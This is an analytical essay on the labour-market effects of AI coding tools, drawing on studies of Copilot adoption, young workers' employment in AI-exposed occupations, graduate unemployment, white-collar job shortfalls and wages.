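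A company usually builds its most valuable software first, so each further project or feature tends to be worth less. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of developers' time at $100 an hour, and a company has ten ideas worth more than the $100,000 cost. If AI halves the hours, a project costs $50,000 and some less valuable ideas become worth building. To keep developers working the same 10,000 hours, the company needs ten more ideas worth between $50,000 and $100,000. If it has only four, its demand for software grows by 40 percent, but the work falls by 30 percent, to 7,000 hours. This is Bessen's inelastic case, caused here by a shortage of ideas.

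Rachitsky's figures give this argument some support. Openings for product managers, who decide what a software team should build, have grown by 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring in the main product jobs has also risen, from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. Ideas may be getting scarcer relative to coding. But companies are advertising 44 percent more engineering jobs than in January 2024, which they would be unlikely to do if they had run out of ideas.

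Schmidt also argues that AI raises productivity faster than demand can grow, and mentions a freelancer who now handles six projects at once. Bessen answers that software output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, thanks to better tools, cloud computing and freely shared code, and employment still grew. Bessen finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would have the opposite effect.

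However, the earlier gain took 22 years. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run than in the short run because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Suppose AI raises output per developer by 50 percent in two years while demand for software keeps growing by 9.3 percent a year. After two years, customers want 19 percent more software, but companies need a fifth fewer developers. Even if AI improved no further, demand would take about four and a half years to catch up, so a developer who lost a job in the second year could wait more than two years for the number of jobs to recover.

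The most serious challenge to Bessen's view is that customers can now make software themselves. David Jayatillake's *Jevons Inversion* gives the example of a small program that someone needs once, to reformat data or produce a report. An AI agent wrote one in seven minutes, for a task that would have taken two hours by hand. Asking the engineering department would have meant waiting weeks. A program with a single user needs no sales team or manual, and much less attention to security and scale. Jayatillake expects far more software engineering than ever, mostly by people who don't think of themselves as engineers, but less work for developers who build similar applications at one company after another.

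Many of these programs take no work from anyone, because nobody would have paid a developer to write them. Others replace products that developers were paid to make. Schmidt, for example, built a newsletter tool and software for managing coaching clients instead of subscribing to existing products. If enough customers do this, software companies will lose revenue and need fewer developers, even though people use more software. Customers and their AI agents would then meet the low-value demand that Bessen's model relies on to create jobs as prices fall.

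Bessen accepts that employment could fall if people no longer wanted new or improved software, or if producing it took no human labour. But Bessen says that for the near future, people must still design new products and check that the software does what the design requires. This argument is more convincing for a bank's payment system than for a restaurant owner's stock list. At the end of 2025, Jayatillake had an agent translate an entire database program into another programming language, and most of the tests failed. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to what customers can build now.

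A large increase in home-made programs could also create work. Schmidt cites Mike Grouchy, another writer on software, who thinks organisations may end up with more software than they can safely run and maintain. Repairing and securing it could employ many developers, unless AI does most of that too.

### How satiation would show up

If customers were reaching satiation, output in Bessen's figures would grow more slowly than output per developer. With output per developer growing at its recent rate of 6.0 percent a year, output growth of only 4 percent would cut the number of developers by about 2 percent a year. The number was still rising in 2025, so satiation had not yet reduced total employment in the occupation. A sustained fall in programmers and developers combined, in both government surveys, would be much better evidence of satiation than a one-month drop in one of them.

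If people made their own software, they would use more programs while software companies' sales stalled. A tool that a restaurant owner makes and never sells has no price, so it probably adds little or nothing to measured output. Economists could then wrongly conclude that people had all the software they wanted, unless they also tracked what people build for themselves.

Customers may also be putting off software projects until prices fall. Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, notes that a company has a reason to wait if a program will be cheaper to write next year. He thinks companies will often go ahead anyway, because they want to experiment and trying an idea now costs so little. If many companies did wait, spending would dip and later recover, but it would stay low if they already had all the software they wanted.

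For a similar reason, the fall in hires is weak evidence that demand for software has been met. Crane and Soto explain that hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects AI to take over more coding soon may stop recruiting before its developers become any more productive. Its customers could want more software than ever in the meantime.

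## How much of the fall in software hiring did AI cause?

AI coding tools probably caused between a tenth and half of the fall in technical hiring at large companies from 2022 to 2024. The range is wide because other factors also reduced hiring in those years. Companies had recruited too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose quickly, and a change in American tax law made developers more expensive to employ. Some companies may also have moved work abroad.

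The fall began too early for AI to have started it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that technical hiring at 5,414 large companies began falling in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and GitHub began selling its coding assistant, Copilot, to large companies in January 2023.

### The other causes

Software companies grew unusually fast during the pandemic, when people spent more of their time and money online. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, Crane and Soto found that employment grew by 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 4.7 percent a year from February 2020 to October 2022. It then shrank by about 1 percent a year. Spending had moved back to shops and restaurants, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022. By mid-2025 employment in these industries was about where it would have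 been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate, so the whole slump could have been a correction. However, American companies were still hiring fewer software engineers in the year to April 2026, when a correction should have ended once employment was back on trend.

The start of the slump closely matches the rise in interest rates. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began its steepest rate increases in forty years. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) found that job advertisements in the 20 percent of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then dropped sharply for the rest of the year. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, where business depends heavily on the cost of borrowing, compared with under 2 percent of workers in the least exposed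 occupations. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the cause.

Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI, but Raymond and Dillon's records also show hiring starting to fall in the same month. The timing is good evidence that AI did not cause the drop in hiring in 2022. It is much weaker evidence about 2024, when far more companies were using AI.

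A general hiring freeze also reduces the number of young workers most, even if employers treat all ages alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year, the number aged 22 to 25 drops by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. So a fall in the number of young programmers doesn't by itself show that AI replaced them.

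The tax change also took effect in 2022. American companies had long deducted research spending, including developers' pay, from their taxable profit in the year they spent it. Under the new rule they could deduct only 10 percent of domestic research spending in the first year and had to spread the rest over the next five. A small company that spends $1 million on developers and makes no profit would owe $189,000 in tax, according to an example in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers.

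*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compared companies the rule already covered, whose financial year ended in December 2022, with companies whose year ended one to three months earlier. Relative to the others, the covered companies cut research spending by 4.5 percent on average, and the most research-intensive ones cut it by 11.6 percent. Companies with easy access to money largely kept up their research and cut share buybacks and other investment instead.

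These figures measure spending, and a small cut in spending can reduce hiring by a much larger percentage. The average company in Raymond and Dillon's study had 823 technical workers and hired about 212 a year. Reducing its technical staff by 4.5 percent solely by hiring less would mean 37 fewer hires, or 17 percent of a year's recruitment. After that one-off cut, the company would go back to replacing people who left, so the rule can't easily explain a slump that lasted for years.

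Congress has since restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs for tax years beginning after December 2024, according to *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?* (Britton, 2025). Openings for developers have risen since early 2025, but hires have not recovered. Advertisements for IT jobs also fell in South Korea, by 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). An American tax rule is unlikely to have caused that fall, but AI might have, since South Koreans use it unusually heavily at work.

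There is little evidence that offshoring caused much of the fall. The tax rule discouraged it, because companies had to spread the deduction for foreign developers' pay over 15 years, compared with five for domestic developers (LeadDev, *What the end of Section 174 means for software developer hiring*, 2025). Raymond and Dillon also count each company's staff worldwide, so moving a job from Seattle to a company's own office in Bangalore would not reduce its total hiring. Average technical hiring in their sample still fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024. Outsourcing to other companies could account for some of that fall.

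### A natural experiment in 5,414 companies

Companies that bought AI tools were already different from companies that didn't, so comparing the two groups is misleading. In the year to September 2022, before they could buy Copilot, the future buyers in Raymond and Dillon's sample grew by 10.5 percent and the others by 5.4 percent. If the buyers later cut back on hiring, it may only have been because they had expanded more during the boom.

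Raymond and Dillon therefore looked for something unrelated to hiring plans that led some companies to buy Copilot sooner. All the companies in the study already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and they reviewed this contract about once a year. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool, and a contract review already brings them together. So a company with a review in February 2023 could buy Copilot more easily that winter than one with a review in November, even if both wanted it equally.

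The review dates are as good as random if they are unrelated to how a company's hiring would have changed without Copilot. GitHub and its customers set the dates before Copilot went on sale, and the month mostly depended on when a customer had first signed up. Companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of software engineers. Those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had pursued the biggest accounts at the start of the year, but allowing for different trends among larger and smaller companies barely changed the results.

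The researchers matched GitHub's sales records with career histories that Revelio Labs, a data company, compiles mainly from LinkedIn. The data cover January 2021 to June 2025 and include companies that employ about 38 percent of American programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Twelve months after a review, companies were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The hiring figure is an average over all reviewed companies. For most of them, the review didn't change whether they had Copilot, because they would have bought it anyway or still did not want it.

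Suppose 100 companies have a review and 20 of them buy Copilot because of it. If a review affects hiring only through Copilot, the other 80 hire as many people as they would have without one, and the 20 account for the entire fall. For hiring to drop by 7 percent across all 100, it must drop by about 35 percent at those 20, assuming they are of typical size. Raymond and Dillon's version of this calculation, using quarterly data, gives 29 percent, which means that a company that would otherwise have hired about 55 technical workers a quarter hired about 39.

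The 29 percent applies only to companies that a review induced to buy Copilot. Companies that bought it without waiting for a review may have responded differently. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, so on this figure alone Copilot might have had no effect. The 7.6 percent is a little more certain, with a margin from about half a percent to about 14 percent.

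Companies might also trim their hiring plans whenever they review contracts, with or without AI. To test this, Raymond and Dillon pretended that each review had happened a year earlier, when companies could not yet buy Copilot, and found no clear fall in hiring. But the test covers only two quarters after the pretend review, and most of the real fall came later. At two quarters, hiring was about 3 percent lower after the pretend reviews and 5 percent lower after the real ones, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Accountant hiring is better evidence against this explanation, because it did not fall after the real reviews, and a general freeze on office staff would have reduced it.

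### Which hires disappeared

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing technical jobs. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each job was coding. The share was 47 percent for software engineers and 7 percent for systems engineers. After companies reviewed a GitHub contract, junior hiring in the four most code-heavy roles fell by about 16 percent relative to junior hiring in the other four, with a margin of error from 7 to 25 percent. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such difference. High interest rates or a tax on research might well reduce junior hiring in general, but they would not obviously reduce it more in code-heavy roles at companies that had just reviewed a GitHub contract.

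At companies that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that buying it lowered this share to 52 percent. Junior hiring fell even though, in experiments, AI tools often help beginners most with individual tasks, which could be a reason to hire more of them. A junior engineer's work often consists of separate, well-defined pieces of code, which are easy to give to an AI tool instead. Experienced engineers also design systems and are responsible for the result.

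Companies kept hiring about as many experienced software engineers but became more selective. In the second half of the year after a review, new recruits to these jobs had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hires from outside the company fell by about 13 percent, while moves by existing staff did not fall detectably, so experienced engineers had fewer chances to change employer.

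Raymond and Dillon found no rise in the number of technical workers leaving, whether by choice or not, and no detectable change in the total number employed. For the average company, 7.6 percent fewer hires means 16 fewer people a year, or 2 percent of its technical staff. That change in total employment is too small for the study to detect reliably after only one year.

Companies also advertised about 14 percent fewer technical jobs a year after a review, though this estimate is imprecise. The advertisements did not stay up detectably longer, so these companies seem to have wanted fewer people. Rachitsky suggests that American tech companies in general are instead struggling to find good people.

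### AI's share of the slump

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring in the sample fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. Raymond and Dillon attribute a fall of almost the same size to Copilot at companies that bought it because of a review, but the similarity is a coincidence. Many companies had not bought Copilot by 2024, so it can't explain the whole drop. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the drop under three assumptions.

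| Assumption | Hires lost per company per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every company had the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only companies that bought because of a review cut hiring | about 3 | 19% |
| All buyers cut hiring as much as those companies did | 8.1 | 51% |

The first two rows leave out most of any cuts at companies that would have bought Copilot regardless of their review date, so they are probably too low if the 29 percent estimate is right. The third row assumes that those companies reacted the same way as the rest, which nobody has shown. Raymond and Dillon conclude that wider contractions account for at least half of the drop. The monthly hiring rate at companies that never bought Copilot supports this, as it fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff.

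"At least half" is still not a strict minimum. Companies that bought Copilot early may have cut hiring more than others did, and some companies may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had bought any AI tools. The calculation would count the second group's cuts as part of the wider contraction.

The average company in the study was 47 years old and had over 8,000 employees, so the estimates may not apply to smaller companies, which could respond to cheaper coding by making more software and hiring more people. The estimates also don't show what happened to total employment. Graduates turned down by large companies may find work at smaller ones, or companies with Copilot may take customers from rivals, which then cut jobs of their own.

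The data also end in June 2025, before coding agents spread. Anthropic began selling Claude Code to businesses that August. For most of the study, Copilot suggested lines of code and answered questions, whereas agents can carry out whole tasks on their own. AI could easily have caused more than half of any fall in hiring since the study ended, and experienced engineers may no longer be as safe.

### Why other studies disagree

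*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. It counted a company as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with other companies, while senior employment stayed about the same. Raymond and Dillon also found that junior workers lost out, but the companies in this study chose whether to adopt, so its estimate of the size of the effect is less reliable.

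The timing is a particular problem for the claim that AI caused the fall. Junior hiring at companies that adopted AI slowed from the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, according to a summary by AI World, a website about AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that OpenAI did not offer a business version with data protection until August 2023, and that even in late 2023 fewer than a tenth of large American businesses planned to use AI in production within six months. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, but the adopters may also have been companies that hired too many people in 2021.

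Raymond and Dillon show how much this matters by comparing companies in their sample that later bought Copilot with companies that never did. After ChatGPT's release, the future buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10 percent relative to the other companies, yet their technical workforce was nearly 7 percent larger. A researcher would conclude that AI destroys jobs or creates them depending on whether they looked only at hires or only at the number employed. Both results come largely from the boom of 2021, when the future buyers hired faster than other companies and then kept those workers.

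In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had practically no effect on earnings or hours, and that workplaces adopting it created and cut jobs at the same rate as before. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite this as evidence that AI did not cause the fall in hiring. But an average over many kinds of workers could easily hide a fall that mainly affects junior coders.

Crane and Soto compared coders with other workers in the same industries rather than comparing companies. They calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of coders has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than that calculation and earlier trends would suggest, a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. They do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, partly because many would-be coders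 would have found other work. Their method removes the effect of anything that hits a whole industry, such as higher interest rates, but not the effect of a tax rule that makes coders in particular more expensive. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which fits AI better than the events of 2022, although a statistical test also finds a break in June 2022.

A shortfall of that size is compatible with Raymond and Dillon's finding of no change in the number of technical workers. If a company with 823 technical workers hires 16 fewer every quarter and people leave at the usual rate, its technical staff will be about 8 percent smaller after a year than it would have been. If half of all companies did this, the number of coders would grow about 4 percentage points more slowly that year, which is close to Crane and Soto's estimate.

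## Are other knowledge jobs shrinking too?

In the United States, the number of people in professional and managerial occupations has kept growing since 2023, although the main office industries have lost about 2 percent of their jobs. The clearest losses are among workers in their early twenties in occupations whose work AI can partly do, such as customer service and software development. These losses began around the same time as the slump in software hiring, so pandemic over-hiring and higher interest rates could explain part of them too.

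### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for companies with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, with cleaners and labourers in the lowest group and software developers in the highest.

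They found no widespread job losses. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these companies grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent (89 percent of its old level instead of 110 percent). The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 show no comparable gap, and their employment in exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

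The 19 percent overstates the share of exposed jobs that young people have lost. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 570 were in exposed occupations and 430 in the others. By June 2026, the number in exposed occupations had fallen by 63 to about 507, and the number in the others had risen by 43 to about 473, so total employment was down by only 20. Some of the 43 would probably have taken exposed jobs in better times. Each of them lowers the exposed number and also raises the other, which inflates the 19 percent.

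Moving to a less exposed occupation isn't always a step down, because these occupations include plumbing, nursing and physical therapy as well as cleaning and warehouse work.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Companies that bought GitHub Copilot also cut back on junior hiring without losing more of their existing staff.

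Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used records of requests to Claude to study how people use AI in each occupation. Some requests hand a task over to the AI, while others ask for help with it. Where the share of requests that hand tasks over was one standard deviation higher (a typical step up), job growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point after 40. In occupations where people mostly use AI for help, young workers' employment did not decline in this way, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

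One possible reason is that AI learns from text, so it is best at what textbooks and written procedures teach. New graduates mostly have this kind of knowledge, while older workers have also learned from practice. Young workers' employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the link is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

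### Rival explanations for the gap

The slump in the tech industry explains little of the gap, which hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. Adjusting for interest rates also makes almost no difference, but their measure of sensitivity to interest rates is imperfect because it predates 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods.

Education is a bigger problem, because comparing the most and least exposed groups largely means comparing educated workers with less educated ones. In the least exposed group, no occupation has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates. At companies with records back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When occupations with similar shares of graduates are compared, the relative fall is 9 points, with a margin of error from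 a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 1. In the larger sample of companies, the estimate drops to 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

It isn't clear which estimate is better. If AI mainly replaces what people learn in school, then adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the 18-point estimate is closer to the truth. If graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

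They also split occupations by the share of workers with degrees. Where that share was below 30 percent, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and this difference extends to workers up to age 30. Where the share was above 70 percent, employment fell overall but differed much less by exposure. The evidence that AI is costing young people jobs is therefore clearer for clerical work than for work that needs a degree.

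A general hiring freeze could also produce such a gap, because exposed occupations get more of their new hires straight from college. But the gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this explanation is weaker.

Part of the decline began before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the group most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and had happened by late 2022. The other 17 points came later, while interest rates levelled off and then declined. If the fall were only a correction to the boom, it would probably have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

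In the American Community Survey, a large national household survey by the US Census Bureau, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The 2-point fall is within the margin of error.

The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 at ADP. But in education, health and public administration, the survey shows young workers' employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while ADP shows it growing 7 points more slowly. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. ADP's sample also contains few small companies, which may have hired some of the young people that larger ones turned away. The 19 percent figure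 is a reasonable guide to large office employers but probably too high for the whole economy.

### New graduates

If employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, more graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using the government's household survey through August 2026. They focused on the summer, when most graduates start looking for work. In earlier years, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in other months. They also thought 2026 might be the first year when enough employers used AI for an effect to show.

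Unemployment among young graduates rose in June and then began to fall, as usual. It did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a wider rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but not against a slow decline. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, but ADP's records show young workers losing ground for most of that time. The survey also reaches few people of this age, so it could easily miss a small rise.

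The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* tracks unemployment and underemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.2 percent were unemployed, the lowest rate in more than a year, while underemployment rose slightly to 42.5 percent, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

An underemployment rate above 40 percent is not new. In the third quarter of 2018, 3.6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed and 41.5 percent were underemployed. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2018) reported that the New York Fed called these the best figures since before the Great Recession. The underemployment rate covers only graduates with jobs, so the two rates together imply that 56.4 of every 100 recent graduates in the labour force had a degree-level job in 2018, and 54.5 in 2026. That loss of about two in every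 hundred is real but small, and the underemployment rate often moves by a percentage point within a year. It was 41.5 percent again in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

Graduates' advantage in finding any job has changed much more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads*, reports that graduates' unemployment rate was above the rate for all workers in only eight months from 1990 to 2018. It has been above it every month since January 2021, and the gap reached a record 1.8 percentage points in April 2025.

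AI can't have started this reversal. Using twelve-month averages, Olson (2026) found in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that graduates lost their advantage in February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. Olson also cites a New York Fed estimate that remote work accounts for about 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, because employers are reluctant to train beginners remotely. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for this explanation, as unemployment in 2026 was related to how much remote work an occupation allows. But in the ADP records, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI only from 18 points to 15.

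The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a different argument against blaming AI. Unemployment has risen by similar amounts among young people with and without degrees. If AI were the cause, it should have risen more among graduates, whose jobs are much more exposed to AI. However, graduates who can't find degree-level work may take jobs that non-graduates would have had, which would raise unemployment in both groups.

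Lichtenberg reports that in 2024, unemployment among recent graduates was 7.8 percent in computer engineering and 7 percent in computer science, but 2.1 percent in nursing. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) compares graduating in computer science or a related subject now to graduating into a major recession.

### The missing white-collar jobs

White-collar employment at all ages has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the American economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

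The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the growth path used for comparison. Employment must have been about 32.6 million in April 2023. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives growth rates for finance, information, and professional and business services, which appear to be roughly the same industries. The table uses these rates to calculate the shortfall in other ways, assuming that the count runs to October 2026.

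| If, after April 2023, white-collar employment had... | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| stayed at its peak | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| followed its 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| grown by 3.7%, like other industries | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |
| added 49,000 jobs a month, as in the previous decade | 34.7 million | 2.8 million |

The last row is probably too high, because it counts the pandemic hiring boom as normal growth and starts from its peak. The 2005–19 path gives a more cautious estimate. If employment was on that path in April 2023, the path has since risen by only about 19,000 jobs a month, less than half the pace of the 2010s. More likely, employment was above the path then, so the 1.5 million already excludes some pandemic over-hiring. But 1.5 million may still be too high, because the American workforce has recently been shrinking and employers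 can't add staff at the old pace if fewer people are available.

Whichever path is right, these industries have been losing jobs while their output has kept growing. They normally add jobs outside recessions, and from 2010 to 2019 they added 569,000 a year, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). In Bessen's model, this means customers are buying more, but not enough to make up for the rise in output per worker. Software developers have so far avoided these job losses.

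The decline in white-collar jobs may have slowed. In June 2026, Axios put the average loss since April 2023 at 19,000 jobs a month, which comes to about 700,000 jobs by May 2026. Burning Glass had reported roughly the same total the previous November, so if both counts cover the same industries, white-collar employment barely changed between November and May.

The Burning Glass researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. They also say employers created the shortfall by hiring fewer people rather than by laying workers off, which fits the ADP records.

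### Customer service, accounting and law

Counting white-collar jobs by industry can mislead, because it leaves out a hospital's lawyer and includes a bank's security guard. The Economic Policy Institute instead counted people by occupation, averaging over the twelve months ending in March of each year.

| Occupations | Change, 2019–2026 | Change, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | +19.2% | +4.9% |
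| Professional and related | +9.7% | +3.1% |
| Office support | −7.2% | +2.9% |
| Sales | −10.2% | −0.4% |

Both skilled groups grew while the office industries cut jobs, so other employers seem to have taken on more skilled workers. Yearly updates to the survey's population estimates may account for some of the growth. Office support shrank substantially after 2019, but all of the loss came before 2023, while few companies were using generative AI.

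These groups are too broad to show what is happening to customer service agents, accountants or lawyers. Customer service shows the strongest signs of decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment has fallen substantially there, as it has in software development. Customer service work consists largely of standard tasks, such as answering common questions, that AI can easily take over, as Heck told a US Senate committee.

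In accounting, AI probably threatens clerks more than accountants. Heck also lists bookkeeping among the jobs that consist mostly of rule-based tasks, such as data entry. Accountants also advise clients and are responsible for the results, and employment in accounting services was still growing in the early 2020s. A firm could therefore need fewer clerks but just as many accountants, although AI agents can now do much of the accountants' analysis too.

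There is even less evidence of job losses in law. Lawyers spend a lot of time dealing with people, and they rank fairly low on the AI exposure score that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, compared with other occupations that people can do from home. But the score dates from 2023, so it probably understates how much legal research and drafting AI can do now.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, accounting and law, and linked their answers to official employment records. They found practically no effect of AI on earnings or hours overall, and no significant effect in any of the eleven occupations. Because the records show what each worker earned, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of exposure scores. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly had chatbots rather than agents.

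### How the findings fit together

The American studies differ in whom they follow, what they measure and what they use for comparison.

| Source | People | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22–25, at ADP's clients | Jobs in exposed occupations | Same age, less exposed occupations | 19% lower |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Summer unemployment | Earlier summers and other groups | No significant rise |
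| New York Fed | Graduates aged 22–27 | Underemployment | 2018 | Up 1 point |
| Burning Glass Institute | All ages, office industries | Number of jobs | 2005–19 path | 1.5 million lower |
| Economic Policy Institute | All ages, skilled occupations | Number of workers | 2023 | Up 3–5% |

Unemployment can hold steady despite a large gap in the ADP records. Exposed occupations lost 63 of the original 1,000 young workers, but total employment fell by only 20. Even if all 20 were looking for work, unemployment would rise by about two percentage points over three and a half years. It would rise less if some of them had gone to graduate school or joined companies outside the sample. Fairlie and Wu would have to detect this small change spread over several summers.

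Underemployment can stay nearly flat for a different reason. Many exposed jobs, such as customer service, don't require a degree, so a graduate who becomes a shop assistant instead would be underemployed in either job. Graduates who move into less exposed jobs that do require a degree, such as teaching, aren't underemployed.

### What has happened to pay

Employers could also respond to AI by paying less, as happened to London's taxi drivers when navigation apps arrived. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of this in base pay. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but this was true at all ages. For young people starting new jobs, pay was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which make up a large part of earnings in many exposed occupations. Employers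 are also often slow to change salaries.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found a larger effect. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in those where people use Claude most. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Slok has argued that cheaper professional services will create jobs, but the study detected no change in employment.

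Edlich and Slok's result is hard to attribute to AI. The losses were largest among service workers, at 24.3 percent, while there was no significant effect on the best-paid workers. Low-wage pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so its growth could have slowed afterwards even without AI.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates started in lower-paying industries.

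This can happen even if no employer cuts pay. Suppose 80 of every 100 graduates used to start in jobs paying $70,000 and the other 20 in jobs paying $40,000, for an average of $64,000. If 20 of those 80 now start in the $40,000 jobs instead, the average drops 9 percent, to $58,000. Payroll records for the better jobs would still show steady starting salaries, because they don't include the 20 graduates who missed out.

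## What skilled work remains once AI writes code and does routine analysis?

When AI writes code and does routine analysis, most of the remaining work is deciding what to make, checking the result, fitting it into existing systems, dealing with clients and taking responsibility. How many people this work can employ depends on how many hours it takes and how long people remain better at it than AI. Both are changing quickly because AI can now complete a good deal of paid work on its own.

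### What AI can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent gets the project's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 percent, and its closest rivals on about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

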